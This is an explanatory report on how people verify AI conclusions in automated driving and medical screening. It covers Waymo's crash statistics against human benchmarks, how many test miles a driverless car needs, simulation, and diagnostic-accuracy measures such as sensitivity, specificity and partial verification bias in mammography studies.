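# Verifying the Conclusions of AI Systems in Driving and Medical Diagnosis

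## What it means to verify an AI system's conclusion

Verifying the conclusion of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means using evidence to check that the conclusion is correct, or that the system is safe enough for its work. This is difficult mostly because of machine learning, in which developers fit a mathematical model to a large set of examples instead of writing out the rules for a decision. The model then produces labels, scores or commands for new cases. Such models now drive cars with no human at the wheel and read scans that determine who receives treatment. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) points out that these models are often too complex for a person to inspect, and that inspection might not help much anyway, because the features inside a model may not match the ones a human would use.

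Regulators, independent assessors, clinicians, drivers and patients still have to act on these models' outputs. Anyone who must decide whether to accept an AI system or one of its outputs is a validator.

### A plastic bag and a clear mammogram

Suppose a car is travelling at 80 kilometres an hour at dusk. Its automated driving system consists of hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions, with no human watching the road. The cameras detect something pale in the lane. The software classifies it as a plastic bag, and the car drives over it.

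The passenger in the back seat has almost no evidence, perhaps only a simplified picture of the road on a screen or a slight bump. McDermid and colleagues note that users of autonomous vehicles may not see individual predictions at all, and here the episode is over before anyone could object. The manufacturer has test results for the software and, if the car kept one, a recording from the cameras. The regulator has the documents that the manufacturer submitted for approval, which contain nothing about this object on this road. Nobody has the object itself to examine. If it was an empty bag, driving on was probably right, since hard braking could have caused a rear-end collision. If the bag had a brick in it, driving on was a bad decision even though the label was correct.

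Suppose a 54-year-old woman attends routine breast screening, and an AI system calls her mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) clear. She has a letter with the result. A radiologist who also reads the mammogram has the image, the system's score, and perhaps some earlier images. But in September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for a system that reports some mammograms as normal with no human reading them. According to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026), the certification covers only examinations that the system classes as clearly normal, and Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt it at once. With or without a radiologist, nobody knows for certain on the day of the screening whether the woman has breast cancer.

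### Three questions

Validators in these two cases may ask three different questions, and evidence that answers one may not answer another. The first is whether the system is reliable enough, across all the roads it will drive or all the women it will assess, for someone to permit or buy it. The second is whether a single output, such as a label or a clear result, is correct. The third is what the system detected and did in a past event, and how harm came about.

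General reliability matters to regulators, the assessors who advise them, and the hospitals and fleet operators that choose between products. Measuring it requires results from many cases, and a percentage alone can mislead. According to Vara, around 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so a program that called every mammogram clear would be right 97% of the time and find no cancer. How reliable a system needs to be also depends on the setting. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical device regulators, lists the seriousness of the condition, whether a later step can catch an error, and whether action follows automatically. The draft does not cover cars, but the plastic bag is a hard case by the same criteria, because a mistake could kill someone and the car acts on the software's output within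 a fraction of a second, without a second reader to check it.

A clinician with a patient in the room needs to know whether the system is right in this one case, as does the patient, and a general rate does not settle that. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, gives an example in its glossary of AI terms: if a well-calibrated model predicts a 20% probability of breast cancer, about 20 of every 100 patients with that prediction will have the disease. Even when the figure is accurate, a patient cannot learn from it whether she is one of the 20. A car passenger also cares whether the system is right in each case, but cannot act on any single output. In practice, the passenger makes one judgement, about general reliability, when getting into the car.

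Accident investigators, courts and insurers need records of past events, and so does a patient who has learned that an all-clear result was wrong. A record might show that the software labelled an object a bag and sent no braking command, but not what the object actually was. If the model is what the FDA calls locked, it produces the same output every time it receives the same input, so the same model in every other car would interpret that picture the same way. Examining one crash can therefore reveal a fault across a whole fleet, but finding out how often the fault will matter requires counting how often such pictures occur.

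### Verification, explanation and understanding

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. According to IEEE's reference page *System Verification And Validation*, verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it is the right system for its users' needs. Suppose the specification for the car requires it to detect every object taller than 20 centimetres at a distance of 100 metres. If tests show that it does, verification succeeds. But if a 15-centimetre block of wood can knock the car off course, the specification was wrong and validation fails. IEEE's *System Validation* states that a system can pass every verification check and still fail validation if the requirements were wrong, incomplete or misunderstood.

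The US standards agency NIST uses the definition of validation in the quality standard ISO 9000, which refers to "a specific intended use". Evidence that a mammography system works for women of 60 does not validate it for women of 40. IMDRF distinguishes the model from the device around it. Developers can test a model on data from outside its training set, but a clinical evaluation has to cover the whole device, including its users and their workflow, because a radiologist may misread the display even when the model has identified a tumour correctly. Machine-learning developers also use "validation" for an early stage in which they compare candidate models and adjust settings. The FDA generally avoids the term for that stage because US device regulation gives the word a specific meaning.

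Both checks require someone to be able to say what the right output would be. *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, an article in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, cites a survey in which engineers listed "lack of an oracle" among the main difficulties of machine learning, meaning that they find it hard or impossible to define the right output for each input. For example, no one has described, in terms a programmer could use, what every plastic bag looks like. Assessors therefore compare outputs with a reference standard, the best available way of finding the true answer, such as a biopsy or several years of follow-up.

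Outside engineering, verification means using evidence to check that a system, or one of its conclusions, is correct or safe enough for a stated use. From here on, this report uses that broader sense, which includes both of the engineers' checks.

An explanation is an account of one output for a person to look at, such as a written reason or a heat map over part of a scan. It may not reflect how the model produced the output. McDermid and colleagues describe the usual methods as approximations that give partial and selective information, and add that they do not justify a decision. A method may show that a model gives great weight to one feature, but the people who chose the data and trained the model have to supply the reasons for accepting that weight.

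Understanding the model is harder, because it requires knowing which internal features and steps produce the outputs, well enough to predict how the system will behave on new cases. Official vocabulary somewhat blurs the difference between explanation and understanding. Both the FDA and IMDRF define "explainability" as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, which is closer to understanding than to a heat map.

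Two AI systems can score almost the same on a test while relying on different information. McDermid and colleagues give an example from intensive care, comparing two neural networks that predict whether a patient will be ready to come off a mechanical ventilator within the next hour. The networks were trained on data from 1,839 hospital admissions and tested on data from 231 others. They were correct 86.5% and 87.1% of the time, which gives a regulator little reason to prefer either. But DeepLIFT, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to the output, showed large differences in what they relied on. One network gave almost no weight to age, gender and ethnicity and relied more on things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths, while the other gave more weight to age and gender. This evidence is useful, but it falls well short of an understanding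 of how the networks reach their conclusions. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, because a model that ignores a characteristic such as ethnicity can still treat groups unfairly.

People can verify an AI system's conclusion without understanding how the system reached it, and they often have to. IMDRF suggests that less explainable models may need more clinical evaluation before clinicians will trust them. This treats test evidence as a partial substitute for understanding the model, and researchers disagree about how far it can serve as one.

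### Why the true answer is hard to get

In breast screening, doctors often learn that a clear result was wrong only long after the screening. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of the last scheduled one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted these cancers in a Swedish trial that compared AI-supported reading with standard reading by two radiologists. Women entered the trial between April 2021 and December 2022, and the results appeared in January 2026. At the end of 2022, a hospital could not have known how many of that year's clear results were wrong. Interval cancers were also rare, at 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, or fewer than a hundred in each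 group of a trial with nearly 106,000 participants.

A later cancer diagnosis may not settle whether the original reading of a mammogram was a mistake. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 119 mammograms from a Swiss programme, each from a woman who had a normal screening result and was then diagnosed with breast cancer within 24 months. Three radiologists reviewed the images without knowing where the cancer had appeared, and the researchers mixed in 90 normal mammograms so that the reviewers would not expect to find something every time. In 82 of the 119 cases (68.9%), the review found no abnormality that warranted further investigation. The tumour may not have existed on the day of the screening, or it may have been there and left no visible sign. If it was there, the normal result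 was a reasonable reading of the image even though the woman had cancer.

Researchers have to choose which of the two to score. In *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System*, a study of mammography in Japan, two radiologists set the reference standard using pathology and other clinical information. If a lesion was apparently not visible on the image, they recorded the image as negative so that the AI system would not be penalized for missing it. The Swedish trial's definition of an interval cancer makes no such exception. An AI system that clears an image with an invisible tumour is correct by the Japanese standard, but the same case can count as a cancer that screening missed under the Swedish definition.

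In many cases, nobody checks whether the system's conclusion was correct. Doctors take a biopsy when something seems suspicious, so a woman with a clear result does not have one, and only later screenings can provide evidence that she was healthy. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a study of women screened at Østfold Hospital in Norway, counted certain high-scoring mammograms as free of cancer only after two further negative rounds, with up to six years of follow-up. Women who moved away or stopped attending would drop out of a sample like that. Driving has a similar gap, because someone can get out and inspect a bag that a car stops for, but nobody goes back to inspect one that it drove over without damage.

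Some questions about what would have happened otherwise can never be answered. Suppose the bag did hold a brick, and the car lost a tyre and hit the barrier. Braking might have prevented the crash, or it might have caused a worse one from behind. Engineers can simulate the alternative, but they have to assume how well the tyres would have gripped and how fast the following driver would have reacted. Randomised trials avoid this problem for groups, because the outcomes of the women who had standard reading show how the women in the AI group would have fared on average without AI. But a trial can't show how any one woman would have fared in the other group.

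Machine-checked mathematical proofs avoid all of these problems. A person or a program writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and separate software, called a proof checker, confirms that each step follows logically from the earlier ones. A reader can accept the theorem without knowing whether the proof came from a mathematician, an AI system or a lucky guess. Once the check succeeds, the evidence is complete and holds for every case the theorem covers. People still have to trust the checker and judge whether the formal statement expresses what they meant, which is close to the engineer's problem of validation. The conclusion that a mammogram is clear cannot be proved this way, because no chain of logic leads from the brightness of the pixels to the absence of a tumour, or from the camera image to the plastic bag.

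### Ways of checking

Validators instead have only partial checks. A clinician can review an output before acting on it, although automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion or to miss what the system did not flag, weakens that review. A regulator can examine a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) argues that outsiders can audit a system, whether or not it is transparent or explainable, if they have access to its documentation and logs. The table lists the main checks by the question each mainly addresses.

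| Way of checking | Who performs it | When | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical testing against a reference standard or a record of driving | Manufacturers, researchers, independent assessors | Mostly before release | General reliability |
| Human review of an output | Clinicians; drivers, where the car has one; sometimes patients | Before or while someone acts on the output | Single output |
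| Audit log: a time-stamped record of inputs, software version, outputs and human interventions | The system writes it; investigators, auditors and courts read it | Written during operation, read afterwards | Past event |
| Mathematical proof that software has a stated property | Engineers with proof software | Usually before release | General reliability, for that property only |
| Runtime monitor: a simpler, separate component that can block or replace an output | The monitor itself, within limits that engineers set | During operation | Single output |
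| Regulatory approval | Regulators and the assessors they recognise | Before release, and again for some changes | General reliability |
| Post-market monitoring: systematic measurement of performance in use | Manufacturers, hospitals, fleet operators, regulators | After release | General reliability, under real conditions |

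## How many miles it takes to test a driverless car

Statistical testing of a driverless car mostly means counting crashes, dividing by the miles driven and comparing the result with the rate for human drivers. An assessor can do this without knowing how the software works. But fatal crashes are so rare that a car more dangerous than a human driver could run for years without killing anyone. Researchers commonly put the American rate at about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven.

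### A record with no deaths

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how much driving a convincing test would take. The simplest case is a car that has never had a fatal crash.

Let r be the car's true number of fatal crashes per mile. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the expected number in n miles is rn, and the chance of having none is exp(−rn). A clean record gives 95% confidence that the car is no worse than a human driver if a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have at most a 5% chance of producing that record. Setting exp(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = 3.0, so n = 3.0/r. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, counting each death as one crash, this comes to about 275 million miles. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. A hundred cars driving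 day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it.

Showing a modest improvement takes far more driving. If a car is 20% safer than human drivers, it would cause about 2.4 deaths over 275 million miles, compared with about 3.0 for human drivers. That difference is too small to detect from a single count, because chance typically shifts such a count by about its square root. The test has to run until the expected difference is larger than this variation. Over about 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause 54 deaths and the car 43. The square root of 43 is 6.6, and a one-sided 95% test needs a difference of 1.645 times that, or about 11, which matches the expected difference. The same hundred cars would need about 225 years to drive that far. Even then, a car that was 20% safer would fail the test about half the time by chance, and raising its chance of passing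 to 80% would take about 11 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a car's release. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has since driven about 100 million miles in six months. No fleet could have done that in 2016, but Waymo drove those miles in a commercial robotaxi service, after release.

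### Counting injuries and smaller crashes

Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so testing their rates takes fewer miles. The human rates in this table are those Kalra and Paddock used, as reproduced in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on Engineering.com. The mileages follow from the two calculations above.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed if the car has none | Miles needed to show a rate 20% lower |
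|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 5 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 70 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 28 million |

A bigger improvement also takes fewer miles to detect. Waymo reported 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, compared with about 117 expected at the human rate. Insurance claims can also reveal a difference sooner, because people file them for damage that is never reported to the police.

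However, a driverless car that injures 80% fewer people than human drivers do will kill 80% fewer only if the same proportion of its victims die. Human drivers injure about 71 people for each person they kill, according to the table's figures, but the ratio for driverless cars could easily be higher or lower. A car that never speeds may have milder crashes, while one whose software occasionally fails to detect a lorry at full speed may have few crashes but severe ones.

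### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It counts every crash in which another party touched its car, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
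|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts using the Poisson method, on the assumption that the human rate is known exactly, so they account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark.

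The improvement varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Other drivers probably caused many of those 88. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

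Waymo employees wrote much of the research behind these figures, including a peer-reviewed 2025 paper that covered 56.7 million miles. The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used a different method on an earlier period, 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million miles without a driver. They started with 1,692 federal crash records from all companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that were on private land, under manual control or too trivial to call a crash, which left 736 they could assess. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of these to the police, and 64 of those 159 involved a Waymo with no driver.

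Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. Its rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on only two crashes. Some of the finer comparisons also rely on very few crashes. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but there were only three such crashes, and the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. That is too wide to show whether Waymo is better or worse than people at avoiding cyclists, although Waymo's newer and larger count shows 86% fewer crashes that injure them.

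Insurance claims are a third source of evidence, and they do not depend on police reports. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo reports that its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population. The three methods rest on different assumptions, and all of them put Waymo well below the human average.

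### Deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles is almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires, but the record is no longer free of deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, fell into the path of another car and died, according to Understanding AI. In August 2026, after the period that Waymo's figures cover, a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Neither account blames the Waymo. But the human death rate also includes crashes in which a driver was not at fault, so a fair comparison has to count such deaths for Waymo too.

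With one fatal crash on the record, the 3.0 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. With two, it becomes 6.3 and the distance rises to about 578 million. For a local benchmark, Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is about twice the national death rate, partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts twice. Against that benchmark, the required distance would be 215 million miles with one fatal crash and 286 million with two. Waymo's mileage would therefore be enough with one fatal crash but not with two, so the result is too sensitive to a single crash to be conclusive.

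Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes, which it reports together with serious injuries. It may have driven enough within a couple of years, since its fleet now covers around 17 million miles a month.

The indirect evidence is fairly good. Waymo's advantage is larger for serious injuries (95%) than for injuries of any kind (82%), whereas one would expect the opposite from a car with rare but catastrophic failures. The mix of crashes also differs. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless crashes from several companies with a national sample of human ones. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of the driverless crashes, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share depending on the definitions. The share of crashes in which a car turns across another's path was also much smaller. So the human ratio of injuries to deaths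 probably does not apply to these cars, and Waymo's serious-injury figures suggest that using it is more likely to overstate deaths than understate them. But three serious crashes are a small sample, and they would not reveal a fault that occurs once in a billion miles.

### Choosing the human benchmark

The crash rate for human drivers is less certain than the rate for Waymo's cars. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. The periods differ, but most of the gap comes from two decisions. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo starts from county records and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. It also raises the human figure to account for unreported crashes. Waymo's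 cars have fewer injury crashes in San Francisco by either benchmark, with a reduction of 90% by Waymo's figures and 76% by those of Teoh and colleagues. The size of the reduction therefore depends on the area used for the human benchmark.

Waymo defends its weighting by arguing that crash rates vary so much from place to place that a citywide or national average would mislead. It accepts that the adjustment is incomplete. For example, crash rates are higher late at night, but the public mileage data for human drivers are annual averages, so no one can use them to adjust for time of day. None of the cities gets much snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo has not yet operated.

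Under-reporting is easier to quantify. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo raises its human benchmark for crashes with any reported injury to account for this. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction in these crashes relative to human drivers would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not adjust its benchmarks for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything favours the human drivers. Teoh and colleagues instead removed the driverless-car crashes that an ordinary person would not have reported.

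Some critics object to using the average human driver as the standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026) called it a "way too low" bar, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of replacing the driving that actually happens, and that a crash rate for sober, attentive people is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, points out that robotaxis are also new cars, while the average American car is about 12 years old and much less safe. The insurance study tested this by comparing Waymo with human drivers in recent models, and the reductions shrank only slightly, from 88% to 86% for property damage and from 92% to 90% for bodily injury.

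Empty cars complicate comparisons of injury rates, because a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was injured in 66% of those with human drivers and 28% of the driverless ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only occupied cars. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in airbag deployments is about the same size as the reduction in injuries, so empty seats are unlikely to explain much of Waymo's overall result.

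### Mileage, redactions and software versions

NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. At first, companies had to report any physical contact. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 set a minimum level of property damage, close to the one that applies when human drivers report to the police. The order covers crashes in which the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact.

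It does not require companies to report how far their cars drive. Calculating a crash rate requires both the number of crashes and the miles driven, and Waymo is the only large US operator that publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail to do this. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that we therefore can't know how common crashes are for the other companies. In China, Understanding AI reports that the robotaxi service Apollo Go has driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but the government publishes no crash data.

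Even the independent studies use Waymo's own mileage, because no other mileage data exist. Waymo publishes its miles by location and a list of the federal crash reports it counted, so that others can repeat the calculation. This doesn't let them check the mileage itself, but the error would have to be very large to change the result. For the true ratio to be 1 (equal performance) instead of the 0.32 that IIHS found, Waymo would have had to drive about 16 million miles and report 50 million.

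According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, companies may also withhold three parts of their crash reports as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was within its permitted operating conditions, and the written description of the crash. Companies differ widely in how much they redact. In a report on an October 2026 crash in Atlanta, which The Machine Record reproduces in *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, Waymo redacted the day and the street names but described each movement of the two vehicles. Waymo partly offsets its redactions by giving crash days and locations in its public downloads. Tesla redacted almost everything for a long time, but a Tesla report from September 2026 that The Machine Record also reproduces is readable, though brief. In it, Tesla describes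 the car driving over a pothole near roadworks at about 29 miles an hour and a passenger later reporting that they had sought medical care.

A readable description can still mislead, because the company writes it. Jang had a language model read the descriptions and judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The model answered no for 20 of the 112 crashes in which an airbag had deployed. None of those 20 descriptions mentioned the airbag, although the company had recorded it in another field of the same form. In 26 crashes the point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion from the descriptions in only 7. Researchers who use these descriptions to decide which crashes count, as Teoh and colleagues did, may be undercounting.

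Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which its car was not part of the collision, even if the car helped cause them. In October 2025 a Waymo drove onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge by mistake and stopped in the right-hand lane. About two minutes later an SUV steered around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo reported the event to NHTSA but does not count it in its figures, because nothing touched the Waymo. The company says this keeps the comparison consistent, since police records do not list human-driven cars that cause a crash without being part of the collision. That is a fair reason, but Understanding AI found that most of Waymo's own mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place, and the rule can miss crashes caused by such mistakes.

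The software changes while the miles accumulate, so the total covers a series of versions, not just the current one. Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool versions when they study features such as automatic braking, that recent driving makes up most of its total, and that splitting the data would leave too little in each part. It instead uses a safety case to judge each new release before deployment. The changes matter more for measuring deaths than injuries. At 17 million miles a month, the human rate would produce about 64 injury crashes, so a release that made the cars crash as often as people would soon be obvious. The national death rate would produce about 0.2 deaths over the same month, and no single release is likely to stay on the road long enough for its fatality rate to be measured. A fleet can also have a good average and still have a specific fault, such as the way Waymo's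 cars passed stopped school buses. Outside researchers cannot sort crashes by release where companies redact the software version.

### Simulation and scenario tests

Simulation lets developers test the software in dangerous situations without endangering anyone, and repeat a situation with one thing changed, such as a wetter road or a cyclist who appears half a second later. In scenario testing, engineers define the situations in advance and run them on a computer or a test track. To estimate a crash rate from the results, they have to multiply the chance of a crash in each scenario by how often that scenario occurs on real roads, and add up the products. The frequencies have to come from real driving, and the estimate leaves out any scenario that nobody thought of.

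Reconstructing real crashes avoids some of the guesswork. Waymo took fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence about deaths, which road mileage cannot yet supply. But these crashes involve only human mistakes, so reconstructing them cannot reveal a new kind of crash that the software might cause.

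*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates continuous, realistic traffic so that crashes arise without being scripted. Over about 6,000 test runs, the open-source driving program Autoware Universe crashed 4.16 times per thousand miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. But the researchers gave the program the exact positions of surrounding objects instead of having it work them out from camera images, so the test covered only how it planned the car's movements. The program would not have had to recognize the plastic bag with a brick inside, because the simulator would have identified it.

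Engineers also have to test the simulator. They can drive a real car through a manoeuvre on a track, simulate the same manoeuvre, and compare the stopping distances, the paths and the gaps to other vehicles. They can run the same software on recorded and simulated camera images of a scene and check whether it makes the same detections and errors. For simulated traffic, they can check whether the artificial drivers brake, change lanes and crash about as often as real ones. The UN's rules on automated driving also call for manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible. A match is evidence that the simulator is accurate only in similar conditions, so agreement on dry tarmac at 30 miles an hour is weak evidence that it is accurate on ice.

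The most demanding test of a simulator is to predict real crashes with it. A developer can forecast how many injury crashes a new release will have, write down the forecast before the release, and compare it with the actual number over the next ten or twenty million miles. The fleet now drives enough for this test to expose a bad simulator within months. There are almost no real deaths to compare with, so a simulated fatality rate depends on the assumption that a simulator that is accurate for ordinary crashes is also accurate for fatal ones.

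## Testing a diagnostic system against the true diagnosis

Disease is much more common than fatal crashes, so testing a diagnostic system takes thousands of patients instead of hundreds of millions of miles. The harder part is finding out which patients are ill.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Suppose an AI system screens 10,000 people, 50 of whom have cancer. It flags 80% of the people with cancer (its sensitivity) and clears 98% of the people without it (its specificity).

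| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 199 | 239 |
| Cleared | 10 | 9,751 | 9,761 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

For someone the system has just flagged, the important figure is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are right. Here it is 40 out of 239, or about one in six. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared people who are healthy, is 99.9%. That figure is high mainly because 99.5% of the group were healthy to begin with. A clear result lowers a person's chance of having cancer from 1 in 200 to roughly 1 in 1,000.

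Predictive value depends on who takes the test. If doctors use the same system in a clinic for people with symptoms, where 1,000 out of 10,000 have cancer, it will raise 800 true alarms and 180 false ones, so more than four in five alarms will be right. In practice, sensitivity may also be higher, since tumours that cause symptoms are often larger and easier to see.

Most systems produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a score triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect system has an AUC of 1. AUC does not depend on how common the disease is, so a system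 with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when the disease is rare.

### Checking only the alarms

A hospital can calculate the 80% figure only if it has found all 50 cancers. Hospitals usually investigate alarms much more thoroughly than clear results, a problem known as partial verification. Suppose a hospital follows up all 239 alarms but only a random tenth of the people whom the system cleared. It finds the 40 cancers among the alarms, but only about 1 of the 10 that the system missed. If it counts only the cancers it knows about, sensitivity appears to be 40 out of 41, or 98%. Specificity appears to be only 83%, because the hospital has checked every false alarm but just a tenth of the correct clear results.

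To correct the estimate, the hospital divides the number of cancers found in each group by the share of that group it checked. This gives 40/1 = 40 cancers among the alarms and 1/0.1 = 10 among the clear results, so sensitivity is 40/(40 + 10), or 80%.

However, the corrected figure depends heavily on chance. The random tenth has about a 35% chance of containing none of the missed cancers, which would give a corrected sensitivity of 100%, and about a 19% chance of containing two, which would give 67%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, simulated a study of 5,000 patients in which only a tenth had the definitive test. The true AUC was 0.75, but 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86, a range as wide as that expected from a fully checked study of about 100 patients. They also examined a published study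 of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. They calculated that one missed case among its 435 participants would have lowered the figure to 70%.

The correction also assumes that the hospital chose patients for follow-up at random, or only by the system's result. If doctors follow up the cleared patients who have a lump or a family history of cancer, they will probably find more than a tenth of the missed cancers, and multiplying by ten will overestimate how many the system missed.

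A hospital that follows up only alarms can calculate their predictive value but cannot estimate the system's sensitivity. It would count 40 correct alarms out of 239 whether the system had missed 10 cancers or 100. To estimate sensitivity, it also has to check a random sample of clear results or match its records against a cancer registry a year or two later. A registry will often be more practical, because a random sample of 1,000 clear results would contain only about one missed cancer. The hospital can find more missed cancers in a sample of the same size by choosing more of the clear results that scored just below the threshold, provided it corrects for the different sampling rates when calculating the estimate.

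Partial verification is common in published research too. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing*, a review of tests for thyroid nodules, found it to be the most frequent source of bias, because studies generally confirmed diagnoses only for nodules that surgeons had removed. Other studies use different reference standards depending on the system's result, such as a biopsy after an alarm and a period of follow-up after a clear result. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better test for the alarms makes both sensitivity and specificity look higher than they are.

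### What each kind of study can verify

| Design | What researchers do | What it can verify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test set | Run the system on stored cases with known diagnoses | Accuracy on those cases | Accuracy on new patients and equipment |
| External validation | Test it at hospitals that played no part in its development | Whether accuracy carries over to those hospitals | Accuracy elsewhere; effect on care |
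| Silent running | Run it on current patients without showing clinicians the output | Whether it works with live data and equipment | How clinicians would respond |
| Reader study | Have clinicians read the same cases with and without AI | Effect on clinicians' accuracy in a test | Effect in routine work |
| Randomised trial | Assign patients by chance to care with or without AI | Effect of the whole arrangement on care and outcomes | Effect in other settings or with a different workflow |

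A large retrospective test can miss problems that appear as soon as a hospital installs the system. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 stored mammograms from five NHS screening services in Britain. The system found 54.1% of the cancers, while the first radiologist to read each image found 43.7%. Its specificity was 94.3%, compared with the radiologist's 95.2%. The researchers then ran the system on 9,266 cases at 12 sites without letting it influence care. The new data differed enough from the old that the system needed a different alarm threshold.

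*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that NHS staff have also run a chest X-ray system silently, without showing its output to radiologists. The system therefore could not delay anyone's care or bias a reading, but the trial also could not show whether radiologists would have acted on a correct alarm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent trials like this one and wide variation in how researchers name and report them.

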